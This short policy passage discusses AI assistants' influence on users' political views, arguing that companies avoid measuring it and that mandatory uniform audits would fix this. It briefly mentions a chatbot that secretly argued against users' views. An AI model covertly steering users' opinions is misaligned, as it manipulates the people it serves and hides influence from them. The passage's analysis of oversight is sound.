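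Measuring an assistant's influence is risky for the company that does it. If a company finds that its assistant shifted a million people's views on a ballot measure by 2 points, journalists, regulators and the losing campaign would all want that evidence. A company that never measures can truthfully say it knows of no such effect. Requiring every large developer to run the same audit would remove this advantage, and would also prevent companies from choosing the baseline that makes their results look best.

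Users liked their chatbot slightly less when it secretly argued against their views, and customers who pay for advice want it to be correct. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to stop memory from making answers less accurate, even if nobody requires it. Developers have much less reason to limit honest influence that users enjoy, so a cap on it would probably need a law or strong public pressure.
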